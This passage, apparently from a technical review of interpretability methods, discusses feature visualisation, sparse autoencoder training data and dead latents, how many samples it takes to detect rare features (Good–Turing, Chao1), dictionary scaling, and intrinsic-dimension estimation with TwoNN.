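Optimisation can also fail to produce anything recognisable. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. Beyond the first layer, optimisation gave only "featureless clouds of color".

The researchers tried changing the size of the random shifts, penalising extreme colours and using other objectives. They also retrained the network with more varied graphics and with noise added to the images. None of this noticeably improved the pictures. They suspect that the network recognises objects from small arrangements of pixels, which is enough for the game's limited graphics but has unpredictable effects on other images. If so, optimisation found inputs that activate the neurons but reveal little about how the network plays.

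The researchers used dataset examples instead. They recorded a few thousand screens from the network's own play, found groups of neurons that tended to be active together, and displayed the patches of screen that activated each group most. Many groups had a clear meaning, such as coins or the left edge of a box. Some remained ambiguous, such as one labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and the researchers warn that a few small patches may not give a complete picture.

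Hilton and colleagues also found that variety in the training data affected how easy the network was to interpret. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels of the game, compared with 84% for 100,000 levels. The individual ratings varied widely, and the paper calls the general hypothesis "highly unproven". But the result suggests that a narrow training set can cause problems that no choice of probe dataset will solve.

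### Why text is harder to optimise

A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there is no series of words between "green" and "red". Language models convert each token to a list of numbers, called its embedding. A researcher can change those numbers gradually, but the result may not correspond to any token.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised a one-token input for each of 924 neurons, without requiring it to match a real token. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the most effective word in BERT's vocabulary. But their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was only 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit".

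Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words use only about 3% of a neuron's potential, so describing neurons in terms of words may be misleading. That comparison covers only one-word inputs, and real sentences might activate the neurons more. It's also unclear why the other 97% matters to someone studying BERT's behaviour if no text can produce it. The model can't receive the optimised inputs in normal use, so they don't show that real inputs can produce the same responses.

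In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler tried to make the optimisation end with real tokens. At each position, they fed BERT a mixture of tokens weighted by softmax(z/T), where z is a list of adjustable scores and T is the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, but the first gets more than 99.99% at 0.1. Gradually lowering the temperature therefore forces the mixture towards a single token.

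Optimisation that started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly often couldn't match the original activation, let alone exceed it. In one case, the best word was "hands", but its weight became so low early on that the optimisation couldn't return to it. In another, a neuron responded to "for" but much less to the words with the most similar embeddings, so the optimisation had little to guide it.

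### Text that the model writes itself

A language model can also generate real tokens by predicting them one after another. *FaithfulSAE* used this method to produce training text for SAEs on seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families. Most samples contained 100 to 120 million tokens.

One comparison measured how many latents two SAEs shared when they differed only in their random initialisation. For Pythia 2.8B, SAEs trained on text generated by the model shared 29% of their latents, compared with 13–22% for SAEs trained on one of three instruction-and-answer datasets. This base model had not been specially trained on that kind of text. For Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text had an advantage of only about 0.1 percentage points over two of those datasets.

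Training SAEs on Pythia 2.8B with text from Pythia 1.4B gave only 23%, even though both models had learned from the same data. This suggests that a model's own text differs from its training distribution, although two random starts are too few to be sure.

The other benefits were mostly small. Researchers often test an SAE by training simple classifiers on its reconstructed activations. Training the SAE on the model's own text gave the best accuracy in 12 of 18 comparisons with two web collections, but in one case the margin was only 0.01 percentage points. On one sentiment test for Gemma, accuracy was 77%, compared with 84% for the better web collection. The reduction in spurious latents was also small in absolute terms. For Llama 3.2 3B, about 35 of the 18,432 latents were spurious, compared with about 50 for the better web collection.

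*FaithfulSAE* reports that its generated text contains between 93% and 99.8% of the vocabulary, and treats this as a sign that the text captures the model's distribution. This is weak evidence, because a token counts even if it appears only once, and the measure ignores the token's contexts. Suggested ways to increase variety are to generate more text, choose the first tokens more evenly, or raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

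Even a perfect sample of the model's text would have gaps. If a topic appears in one generated document in a million, and documents average 500 tokens, a sample of 100 million tokens has about an 18% chance of including it. A model may also recognise things that it rarely writes, such as unusual spelling mistakes or a user's request for something harmful, so a sample of its own text may cover only part of what it has learned.

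### Finding inputs from a latent's effects

A latent that never activates on the available text is often called dead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, looked for inputs that would activate such latents by examining what they do to the model's output. One of their methods converts a latent's direction v into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

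w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm rescales the direction, and W_U is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into predictions. The latent makes tokens with high scores more likely. The other method sets the latent to a high value while the model reads 32 short prompts, then finds the tokens whose scores change most. Another language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

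Gur-Arieh and colleagues selected 1,850 latents from Gemma 2 2B that had appeared dead on a public interpretability website. For each latent, they had a language model write 150 sentences to fit the descriptions, and they made another 1,450 sequences by randomly combining the tokens they had identified. Of the latents from the model's residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, 62% activated on at least one prompt. The figure was 9% for latents from the MLP layers, which transform that information. In total, 576 latents activated.

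For 73% of the 576 latents, a prompt made of the start token and one other token was enough. This suggests that the original dataset had missed some very simple inputs, perhaps because each text has only one position directly after the start token. This result doesn't show that the latents respond to the same tokens in ordinary sentences. A test with the same number of prompts made from random tokens would help show how much the descriptions contributed.

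A latent's effects don't always reveal what activates it. One feature was active in sentences about business and competition but made words about war more likely, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 latents that had passed their accuracy tests. The two descriptions were similar for only 41% of the latents and had no clear relationship for 13%.

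In the same study, a language model wrote sentences that should or shouldn't activate a unit according to its description. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on top-activating examples correctly predicted which set would have the higher average activation 86% of the time. Descriptions from the two output-based methods were correct 71% and 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Output-based descriptions are accurate enough to suggest inputs to try, but less reliable than real examples when those are available. They also work poorly for units whose role is hard to express as a token, such as a latent that tracks position in a text.

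*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. Steering, which means activating a feature artificially, is an alternative to choosing top-activating images from an evaluation dataset.

### Reach and frequency

A valid generated input proves that a response is possible, even if the dataset contains no example that produces it, but doesn't show how often the response occurs. Optimisation reaches the patch (0, 1) for neuron B whether such patches are common in photographs or almost never appear. A map built from one optimised image per neuron would give the same space to a neuron active in every photograph as to one active in one photograph in a billion.

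The strength of an optimised response doesn't fill this gap. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimised inputs for SAE latents in an image generator that forms a picture over many steps. One latent produced human figures at two of the three steps where it had been most active, and the corresponding dataset examples also contained people. But its strongest optimised activation came at the one of these three steps where it had least often been among the most active latents.

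Text sampled normally from a language model preserves the frequencies with which the model writes things, so rare things stay rare. Raising the sampling temperature makes them more common but distorts the frequencies. In principle, a researcher could correct for this by weighting each text x by p(x)/q(x), where p is its probability under normal sampling and q its probability at the higher temperature, but the weights become unmanageable for long texts. If the two probabilities differ by 5% per token in the same direction, the weight of a 200-token text changes by a factor of about 17,000, so a few texts could dominate the estimate. Optimised images can't be corrected this way because they don't come with the necessary probabilities.

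A more practical approach is to use generated inputs to decide what to look for, then count how often it appears in a real dataset. After finding that B responds to patches that are brighter on the right, a researcher could count the photographs that contain such patches. If there are none, the response may still occur in photographs outside the dataset, but the more photographs the researcher checked, the rarer it is likely to be.

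## How many samples it takes to catch rare features

A short calculation shows how rare a response must be if it never appears in a sample, and how many samples it takes to catch a feature of a given frequency.

### The chance of missing a feature

Suppose a feature is active in a fraction p of the activation vectors that a distribution produces. One random vector misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent vectors all miss it with probability

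(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation is very close when p is small. On average, the feature should appear np times. The chance of missing it is 37% if np is 1 and 5% if np is 3, so it takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of catching the feature. Conversely, a feature that never appears in n samples probably has a frequency below about 3/n.

If a feature has a frequency of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 activations, the size that *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* calls "often sufficient", would miss it 37% of the time. A sample of a million would miss it about once in 22,000 attempts.

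A picture of a whole layer should include many features. If K features each have a frequency of at least p, the chance of missing one or more of them is at most the sum of their separate chances, K e^(−np). This holds even if some of the features tend to occur together. To keep the chance below δ, it is enough to take

n ≈ (1/p) ln(K/δ)

For 1,000 features with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 and a 5% chance of failure, this is 100,000 × ln(20,000), or about 990,000 samples. The atlas's million activations would just be enough. The number of features has little effect, since a million such features would need only 1.7 million samples. Rarity matters much more, since a thousand features ten times as rare would need 9.9 million.

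In these formulas, p is the feature's frequency among the recorded activations, which can be much lower than its frequency among photographs. Suppose a feature appears in 1 in 1,000 photographs and occupies 1% of the positions in each of those. The atlas method records one position per photograph, so p is 1 in 100,000. A sample of 100,000 photographs would include about 100 with the feature, but there is a 37% chance that none of the recorded activations would include it. Recording every position would almost certainly catch the feature, but would produce hundreds of times as many vectors to map.

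### From one instance to a visible one

A single instance is rarely enough for a visualisation. The chance that a feature appears fewer than k times is approximately

e^(−np) × [1 + np + (np)²/2! + … + (np)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

The table applies this to features with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. The last column uses the same sum of separate chances as before.

| Instances required | Samples for a 95% chance with one feature | Samples for a 95% chance with all of 1,000 features |
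| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300,000 | 990,000 |
| 20 | 2.8 million | 4.2 million |
| 100 | 11.7 million | 14.4 million |

Cunningham and colleagues needed 20 fragments to describe a unit, so their rule corresponds to the middle row.

In an activation atlas, a rare feature must also make up enough of a grid cell to be visible, because each icon shows an average. The atlas viewer on Distill, the online journal that published the original atlas, offers grids from 20 by 20 to 320 by 320. If a million activations were spread evenly, each cell would hold 2,500 on the coarsest grid and about 10 on the finest. A feature that occurs once in 100,000 activations would supply about ten of the million. Even if all ten landed in one cell, they would make up only 0.4% of it on the coarsest grid, though they could fill it on the finest.

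Collecting more activations wouldn't help on the coarsest grid. With ten million, the cell would contain 100 instances of the feature among 25,000 activations, which is still 0.4%. A larger sample makes a rare feature visible only if the researcher also uses a finer grid. With 100,000 activations, the finest grid would have about one per cell, and its icons would mostly show single activations instead of averages.

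### Tokens from the same text

Neuronpedia, a website with pages about the latents in many dictionaries, lists how much text each page draws on. One page for the language model Gemma 2 2B lists 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens from the Pile, or about 2.1 million tokens. That page's latent is active on 0.005% of tokens, so the sample should contain about 105 examples. If tokens were independent, a latent active on one token in ten million would have about an 81% chance of being absent from a sample of that size. Neuronpedia lists 36,864 prompts of the same length for another latent, which would lower that chance to 62%. A 95% chance of seeing the rarer latent active at least once would take about 30 million tokens.

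Researchers sometimes label a latent "dead" if they find no activations in a large sample. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, and counted a latent as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens. By this test, 2% of the latents were dead in the SAE with about 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. A latent active on one token in ten million would have a 37% chance of being counted as dead, so some of these latents may have been rare instead of dead.

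Tokens from one text are not independent, because a text that mentions a subject once is likely to mention it again. Suppose the rare latent is active on ten tokens in every prompt where it is active. Its overall frequency is still one token in ten million, but it is now active in a tenth as many prompts. The chance that the Neuronpedia sample misses it rises from 81% to 98%. The sample's 2.1 million tokens are then as likely to catch this latent as about 210,000 independent tokens would be.

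Statisticians have a general formula for this effective sample size. For texts of m tokens each,

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between two tokens in the same text. In the example, each active token has nine active companions among the other 127, so ρ is about 9/127 and the denominator is 10.

The effective sample size of the same text therefore differs between features. For a latent that is active at most once per prompt, it is the full 2.1 million tokens. For one that is active on every token of any Welsh text, it is only 16,384 independent samples, one per prompt. The prompts may not be independent either if several come from the same document or website.

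The problem can be severe for images too. The pathology dataset described earlier has 100,000 tissue patches from 86 slides. If a feature occurs on only 1% of slides, 42% of datasets with 86 slides would lack it, no matter how many patches the researchers cut from each slide. Adding slides would help much more than cutting more patches from the same slides.

### Estimating the missing mass

So far, the calculations have required the frequency of a feature, which researchers usually don't know. Good–Turing estimation avoids this by using the sample itself. Sort the activations into kinds and let F₁ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is then

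F₁/n

*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) credits this estimator to a 1953 paper by Good and derives it by leaving out one item at a time. When an activation is left out, its kind is missing from the rest of the sample only if that kind appeared once. The fraction of activations for which this happens is F₁/n, which estimates how often an extra activation would be of a new kind.

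The algebra gives the same result. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected missing mass after n draws is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. In n + 1 draws, the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once is (n + 1) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, and dividing this by n + 1 gives the expected missing mass after n draws. *Forking* (2026), a paper about overfitting, sets out this identity and notes that F₁/n estimates the missing mass after n − 1 draws rather than n. The difference is never more than 1/n, so it hardly matters for a large sample.

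*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) compared Good–Turing estimates with the true missing mass for two artificial distributions. Over 100 trials, the estimates were close to the true values on average, and they varied less as the sample grew. Good–Turing estimation is harder to apply to activations because their kinds aren't defined in advance and the draws may not be independent.

The estimate can be zero even when something is missing. In the earlier example with land animals and boats, many samples of 10,000 photographs contain no boat. F₁ is then zero, and so is the estimate, although the true missing mass is 0.01%. An estimate of zero is evidence only that the missing mass is probably no more than a few times 1/n.

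Repetition within documents biases the estimate downwards. If a rare kind appears ten times in one document and nowhere else, it doesn't count towards F₁, even though the sample would have missed it without that document. *Forking* used training text to estimate how often new text would continue a given context in a way not seen before. The estimates closely tracked how this rate varied with the context's frequency, but were too low overall. Repetition within documents could have caused the underestimate, but there may be other explanations.

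A simple remedy is to count documents instead of tokens. The number of kinds that appear in exactly one document, divided by the number of documents, estimates how many new kinds the next document will contain.

### Unseen kinds and accumulation curves

The total probability of the unseen kinds is different from the number of them, and *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) treats the two as separate estimation problems. The Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen kinds is

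F₁²/(2F₂)

where F₂ is the number of kinds that appear exactly twice. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) traces it to a 1984 paper by Chao and describes it as a lower bound.

To see why F₁²/(2F₂) is a lower bound on the number of unseen kinds, let λᵢ be the average number of times kind i appears in samples of this size. The expected numbers of kinds that appear zero times, once and twice are about Σe^(−λᵢ), Σλᵢe^(−λᵢ) and ½Σλᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most the first sum times Σλᵢ²e^(−λᵢ). So, in expected values, F₁² is at most 2F₂ times the number of unseen kinds, and the two sides are equal if every kind is equally common.

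Suppose a sample of 1,000 activations contains 150 kinds, of which 30 appear once and 15 appear twice. The estimated missing mass is 30/1,000, or 3%, and Chao1 gives at least 30²/(2 × 15) = 30 unseen kinds.

The true number could be vastly higher. If the distribution also included a million extremely rare kinds with a combined probability of 0.1%, they would add about one kind to F₁ and almost nothing to F₂. The Good–Turing estimate would correctly rise from 3% to 3.1%, but Chao1 would rise only from 30 to 32. We can therefore learn a good deal from a sample about how often new activations will be unfamiliar, but very little about how many unfamiliar kinds exist.

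An accumulation curve shows the same information graphically. It plots the number of distinct kinds found so far as activations are added in random order. The curve's slope is the chance that the next activation belongs to a new kind, which is the missing mass. In the example, the slope is about 0.03, so 100 more activations should reveal about three new kinds. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* estimates that the slope falls by 2F₂/n² with each draw, which here is 0.00003.

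An accumulation curve can look flat while it is still rising. After a million activations, a slope of 0.00001 new kinds per activation would be invisible on most plots, but another million activations could still reveal up to ten.

*Blind-Spot Mass* extends Good–Turing estimation to cases where one appearance isn't enough. The probability that the next activation belongs to a kind seen fewer than k times is roughly the share of the sample that belongs to kinds seen at most k times. In the example, 30 kinds appear once and 15 appear twice, accounting for 60 of the 1,000 activations, so for k = 2 the next activation has about a 6% chance of belonging to a kind seen at most once. With k = 20, the same calculation would estimate how much of the distribution has too few examples to be described under Cunningham and colleagues' rule.

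### How the division into kinds changes the verdict

These estimates, like mass coverage, depend on how finely the researcher sorts the activations. The table shows four hypothetical ways of sorting the same 1,000 activations, including the one used above.

| Division | Kinds found | Appear once | Appear twice | Missing mass | Unseen kinds (Chao1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad subjects, such as animals | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | At least 1 |
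| Objects, such as dogs | 150 | 30 | 15 | 3% | At least 30 |
| Objects in settings, such as dogs on grass | 500 | 300 | 90 | 30% | At least 500 |
| Distinct vectors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | Undefined |

The sample is nearly complete for broad subjects, but the combinations of object and setting it contains account for only about 70% of the total probability. Calling a sample large enough means little without specifying how the data is divided into categories.

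Clustering algorithms can make the estimates meaningless. If a researcher fits 100 clusters to a sample and then assigns each new activation to the nearest one, no activation can ever belong to a new kind. If the sample contained only animals, a boat would be assigned to the closest group of animals. One solution is to count the activations that have no other activation within a chosen distance. Their share of the sample estimates the chance that a new activation would be farther than that from every activation in the sample. The researcher still has to choose the distance, just as they had to choose the clusters, and the number of samples needed for a given distance depends on the activations' intrinsic dimension.

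If SAE latents are used as the kinds, several are usually active on the same token, so F₁/n estimates the average number of new latents on the next token rather than the chance that the token is of a new kind. The estimate also leaves out any feature of the network that has no latent of its own.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

A feature can appear many times in an SAE's training sample and still have no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE.

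The researchers tested 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Claude a prompt that mentioned it and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then wrote explanations of these latents, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

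Common concepts nearly always had latents and very rare ones usually didn't. In each SAE, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens. If mentions were independent, a random sample of 36 million tokens would have about a 95% chance of including a concept that rare, so it is much easier to collect a sample that includes rare concepts than to train an SAE that has a latent for each of them.

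Templeton and colleagues infer that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. They also argue that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. If each feature needed 100 examples, a billion features at that frequency would take about 100 billion tokens. By comparison, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested training budgets from 5 million to 500 million tokens.

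Word searches are a crude measure of frequency because words like "lead", which is both an element and a verb, have several meanings. The SAEs' training text also closely resembled Claude's own, so the missing latents may partly reflect how well Claude had learned the rare concepts. A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A reader who browsed the dictionary one latent at a time would probably miss the concept.

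### Common features that absorb latents

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary cover concepts that a smaller one already had. The smallest of the three SAEs had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Other extra latents seemed to represent new concepts, such as a group for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest SAE.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, proposed a model of how training divides latents between features. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular directions, which is not quite true of real networks. Training then amounts to choosing the number of latents nᵢ for each feature i to minimise

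Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is the feature's frequency, Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it has nᵢ latents, and N is the size of the dictionary.

If each feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough to represent it, and the best dictionary of N latents represents the N most common features. But some features vary continuously, and their activations form a curve or surface that Michaud and colleagues call a feature manifold. When they trained SAEs on points around a circle, the SAEs kept reducing the loss by dividing the circle into ever smaller arcs, each with its own latent.

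Training can leave rare features without latents when extra latents for a common feature reduce the loss more. Suppose a circular feature is active on one token in ten, and so many latents already cover arcs of the circle that another would reduce the loss on those tokens by only 0.00001. Averaged over all tokens, the reduction is 0.000001. If the loss on a feature with no latents is 1, a latent for a new feature that is active on one token in ten million would reduce the average loss by at most 0.0000001. Training would therefore favour another latent for the circle over one for the new feature.

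In the general version of the model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. If α is smaller than β, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would discover only five times as many features. In one simulation where the most common feature was the only manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

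Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. They measured a β of about 0.05 for artificial features shaped like hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, which would make the problem plausible. But when the features also varied in strength, as they think real ones do, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They think this is probably the best argument against the problem occurring in practice.

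Their estimate of α is less convincing. In two SAEs for Gemma, the frequency of the r-th most common latent fell roughly as r^−0.57 and r^−0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula the exponent is −(1 + α), so these measurements would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow.

They also looked for pairs of latents with nearly identical directions, which should be common if many latents share a manifold. They found few in the Gemma SAEs and noticeably more in an SAE trained on InceptionV1, but those in the InceptionV1 SAE may have been duplicates.

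Templeton and colleagues' threshold doesn't show whether discovery keeps up with the dictionary's size or lags behind it. In the model, the lowest frequency at which a feature gets a latent falls as N^−(1+α) if discovery keeps up and as N^−(1+β) if it lags. Both are close to the observed 1/N when α and β are small.

### Dictionaries for a chosen subject

Concepts are less rare in training text restricted to their subject. Suppose a physics concept is active on one token in ten million on the web and occurs only in physics text, which makes up 0.5% of the total. Within physics text, it is active on one token in 50,000. It would be active on about 280 tokens in 13.9 million tokens of physics text, but on only one or two in the same amount of general text.

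Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used this approach with a 16,384-latent SAE for Gemma 2B. Starting from 9,200 tokens of physics papers, they searched OpenWebText for similar passages and collected 13.9 million tokens. They then continued training the SAE on this text. For comparison, they continued training the same SAE on all of OpenWebText.

To see which concepts the latents represented, they listed the ten output tokens that each latent promoted most. The specialised SAE's lists included more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the general SAE's lists did. This evidence is indirect, since a latent's effects on the output don't always match the inputs that activate it.

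In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They then switched off latents related to gender and tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Its accuracy for the worst-performing group was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs specialised on 8 million tokens of text similar to five example biographies.

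After the researchers retrained the classifier, the difference shrank to half a percentage point (89.0% and 89.5%). They also used the balanced data to rank the latents for removal, which someone with only the biased data couldn't do. Gender isn't a rare concept, so the experiment shows that specialised latents can be useful, but not that they capture rare features.

Even within a narrow subject, ordinary training favours the most common concepts because it minimises the average loss. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried an objective that puts more weight on badly reconstructed examples:

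(1/t) ln[(1/M) Σ e^(tLⱼ)]

Here Lⱼ is the loss on example j, M is the number of examples, and t controls the emphasis on high losses. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the result is close to the average of 2 when t is near zero, but 2.93 when t is 10. In a small test model, a very high t reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, it also produced latents whose written explanations better predicted when they would be active. Specialised SAEs trained in the ordinary way were no easier to explain than the general one.

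The starting examples largely determine what a specialised SAE can find. Training repeatedly on the physics examples improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics questions in a different format. Muhamed and colleagues warn that unrepresentative examples can cause an SAE to miss relevant concepts. Researchers must also choose a subject in advance, so the method is better suited to filling a suspected gap than to discovering an unexpected one.

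## Sample size and the dimension of the activation manifold

Activations that vary continuously don't fall into natural kinds, so distance is a better way to judge a sample of them. A sample covers a set to resolution ε if every point in the set is within ε of a sampled one. The number of samples needed for this depends mainly on the set's intrinsic dimension.

### Covering numbers

A line of length 1 divides into 1/ε segments of length ε, a unit square into (1/ε)² small squares, and a d-dimensional unit cube into (1/ε)^d small cubes. One point in each piece covers the whole to a resolution of roughly ε, so the covering number of a d-dimensional set is on the order of (1/ε)^d. If ε is 0.1, this is 100 points for two dimensions, 100,000 for five and 10²⁰ for twenty. Curvature affects the constant factor but not the exponent.

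A random sample has to be larger, because many points land in pieces that already contain one. If all K pieces are equally likely, the earlier formula for catching K features gives about K ln(K/δ) samples to keep the chance of missing a piece below δ. For five dimensions and a 5% chance of missing a piece, this is about 1.45 million samples, more than the million activations in the original atlas. If some pieces are less likely than others, the rarest ones determine how many samples are needed.

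Conversely, the typical distance from a point to its nearest sampled neighbour shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples.

| Dimension d | Fall in distance from 100,000 to a million samples | Increase in sample size needed to halve the distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 68% | 4 times |
| 5 | 37% | 32 times |
| 10 | 21% | About 1,000 times |
| 20 | 11% | About a million times |
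| 100 | 2% | About 10³⁰ times |

In 20 dimensions, cutting each axis in half creates more than a million pieces, so a million samples average about one per piece even at this coarsest division.

This suggests another explanation for Carter and colleagues' remark that 100,000 activations were "often sufficient". If a layer's activations lie on a manifold of about 20 dimensions, atlases made from 100,000 activations and from a million could look similar without either sample coming close to covering the manifold.

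### Recovering a manifold's shape

A sample doesn't have to be very fine to reveal a manifold's basic shape. In *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2008) proved how many random points are enough. They draw a ball of a suitable radius around each point and merge the balls. If the points are dense enough, the merged region very probably has the same homology as the manifold, which roughly means the same number of separate pieces, holes and enclosed cavities.

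For example, six evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, each with a ball of radius 0.6, produce a ring with one hole, like the circle itself. Randomly placed points leave uneven gaps, so it takes about 30 for a 95% chance of a complete ring.

Niyogi and colleagues express the required sample size in terms of a condition number, which limits how sharply the manifold bends and how close it comes to touching itself. If two parts of a curve that are far apart along its length came within 0.5 of each other, balls of radius 0.6 would join them and create a false connection. Smaller balls would avoid this but require more samples. The samples have to be dense at the scale of the balls, so their number still grows exponentially with the dimension.

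The theorem allows some noise, provided the samples stay near the manifold. For example, one stray point at the centre of the six-point ring would fill the hole. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (Balakrishnan, Singh and colleagues, 2011) extended the approach to several kinds of noise by drawing balls only around selected points.

Real activations may violate these assumptions. The folded sheet of the two-pixel layer has a sharp crease, where the curvature is unlimited, so the theorem doesn't apply to it at any sample size. The method might still work, since the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Activations may also form regions with different numbers of dimensions, as when a line sticks out of a flat area. *Tight bounds for the learning of homotopy* (2022) extends the theorem to some sets that aren't manifolds, but also constructs examples in which the merged balls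 never have the right homology.

Rare features cause another problem, because a few isolated activations could be noise or the only sign of a rare cluster. Persistent homology, which repeats the calculation over a range of radii, cannot distinguish improbable features from probable ones, and a small proportion of bad samples can change its result arbitrarily (Blumberg, Gal and colleagues, 2012).

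Even if a layer met all the conditions, researchers would need its condition number to calculate a sample size, which they could only estimate from samples. The theorem also concerns only the manifold's shape, not what its parts represent.

### Local and global dimension

Suppose a network processes pictures of one object rotating through a full circle. The activation vectors form a closed curve, and a single number, the angle, locates any point on it. The curve's local, or intrinsic, dimension is therefore 1. But the curve might wind through 50 perpendicular directions in activation space, and its global dimension would then be 50.

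The local dimension determines how quickly neighbour distances shrink as the sample grows, while the global dimension determines how many directions are needed for a linear summary such as the one Dey and colleagues made for InceptionV1. A global dimension much larger than the local one is a sign that the manifold is curved.

### The TwoNN estimator

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced a widely used estimator of local dimension called TwoNN. It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second-nearest, r₂. If the points have roughly constant density over that short range, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows a simple rule:

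P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

The density itself doesn't appear in the formula. In one dimension, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In ten dimensions, this is true for only about one point in a thousand. TwoNN finds the dimension that best fits the observed ratios:

1. Calculate the distances between the points, and find r₁ and r₂ for each one.
2. Divide r₂ by r₁ to get each point's ratio μ.
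3. Sort the N ratios from smallest to largest. The i-th ratio's position gives the estimate i/N for the share of ratios no larger than it.
4. Discard the largest 10% of the ratios, because a few extreme values can distort the result.
5. Plot −ln(1 − i/N) against ln μ, and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

A shortcut uses only the median ratio, μ. Setting the share in step 3 to one half gives d = ln 2/ln μ, a formula that also appears in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026). A median of 1.035 would imply about 20 dimensions.

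Facco and colleagues tested TwoNN on 2,500 points from each of several artificial distributions. The estimated dimension was 13.9 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values, the estimate was 22.2, but only 6.1 without step 4.

The estimated dimension depends on the sample size, because neighbours are closer together in a larger sample. Facco and colleagues took points on a plane and added a little noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points, TwoNN correctly gave 2. With more points, the distances between neighbours became comparable to the noise, and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the calculation on random subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range where the result is stable. For 1,032 images of handwritten 2s, the estimate was stable at 13.4 between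 300 and 500 images, and the full set gave a higher value.

*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduces Gride, a version of the estimator that can compare more distant neighbours. Gride is less sensitive to noise and can show how the dimension changes with distance.

If researchers record activations at every position in each photograph, a vector's nearest neighbours may come from overlapping patches of the same photograph, and TwoNN may then mostly measure variation within photographs. Recording one position per photograph, as the atlas method does, avoids this.

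### Layer-by-layer estimates for image classifiers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers. For each network, they used 500 images from each of the seven largest ImageNet categories, estimated the dimension separately for each category, and averaged the results. In most of the networks, the estimates rose in the early layers and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet networks, they peaked at 100–120, between a fifth and two fifths of the way through the network.

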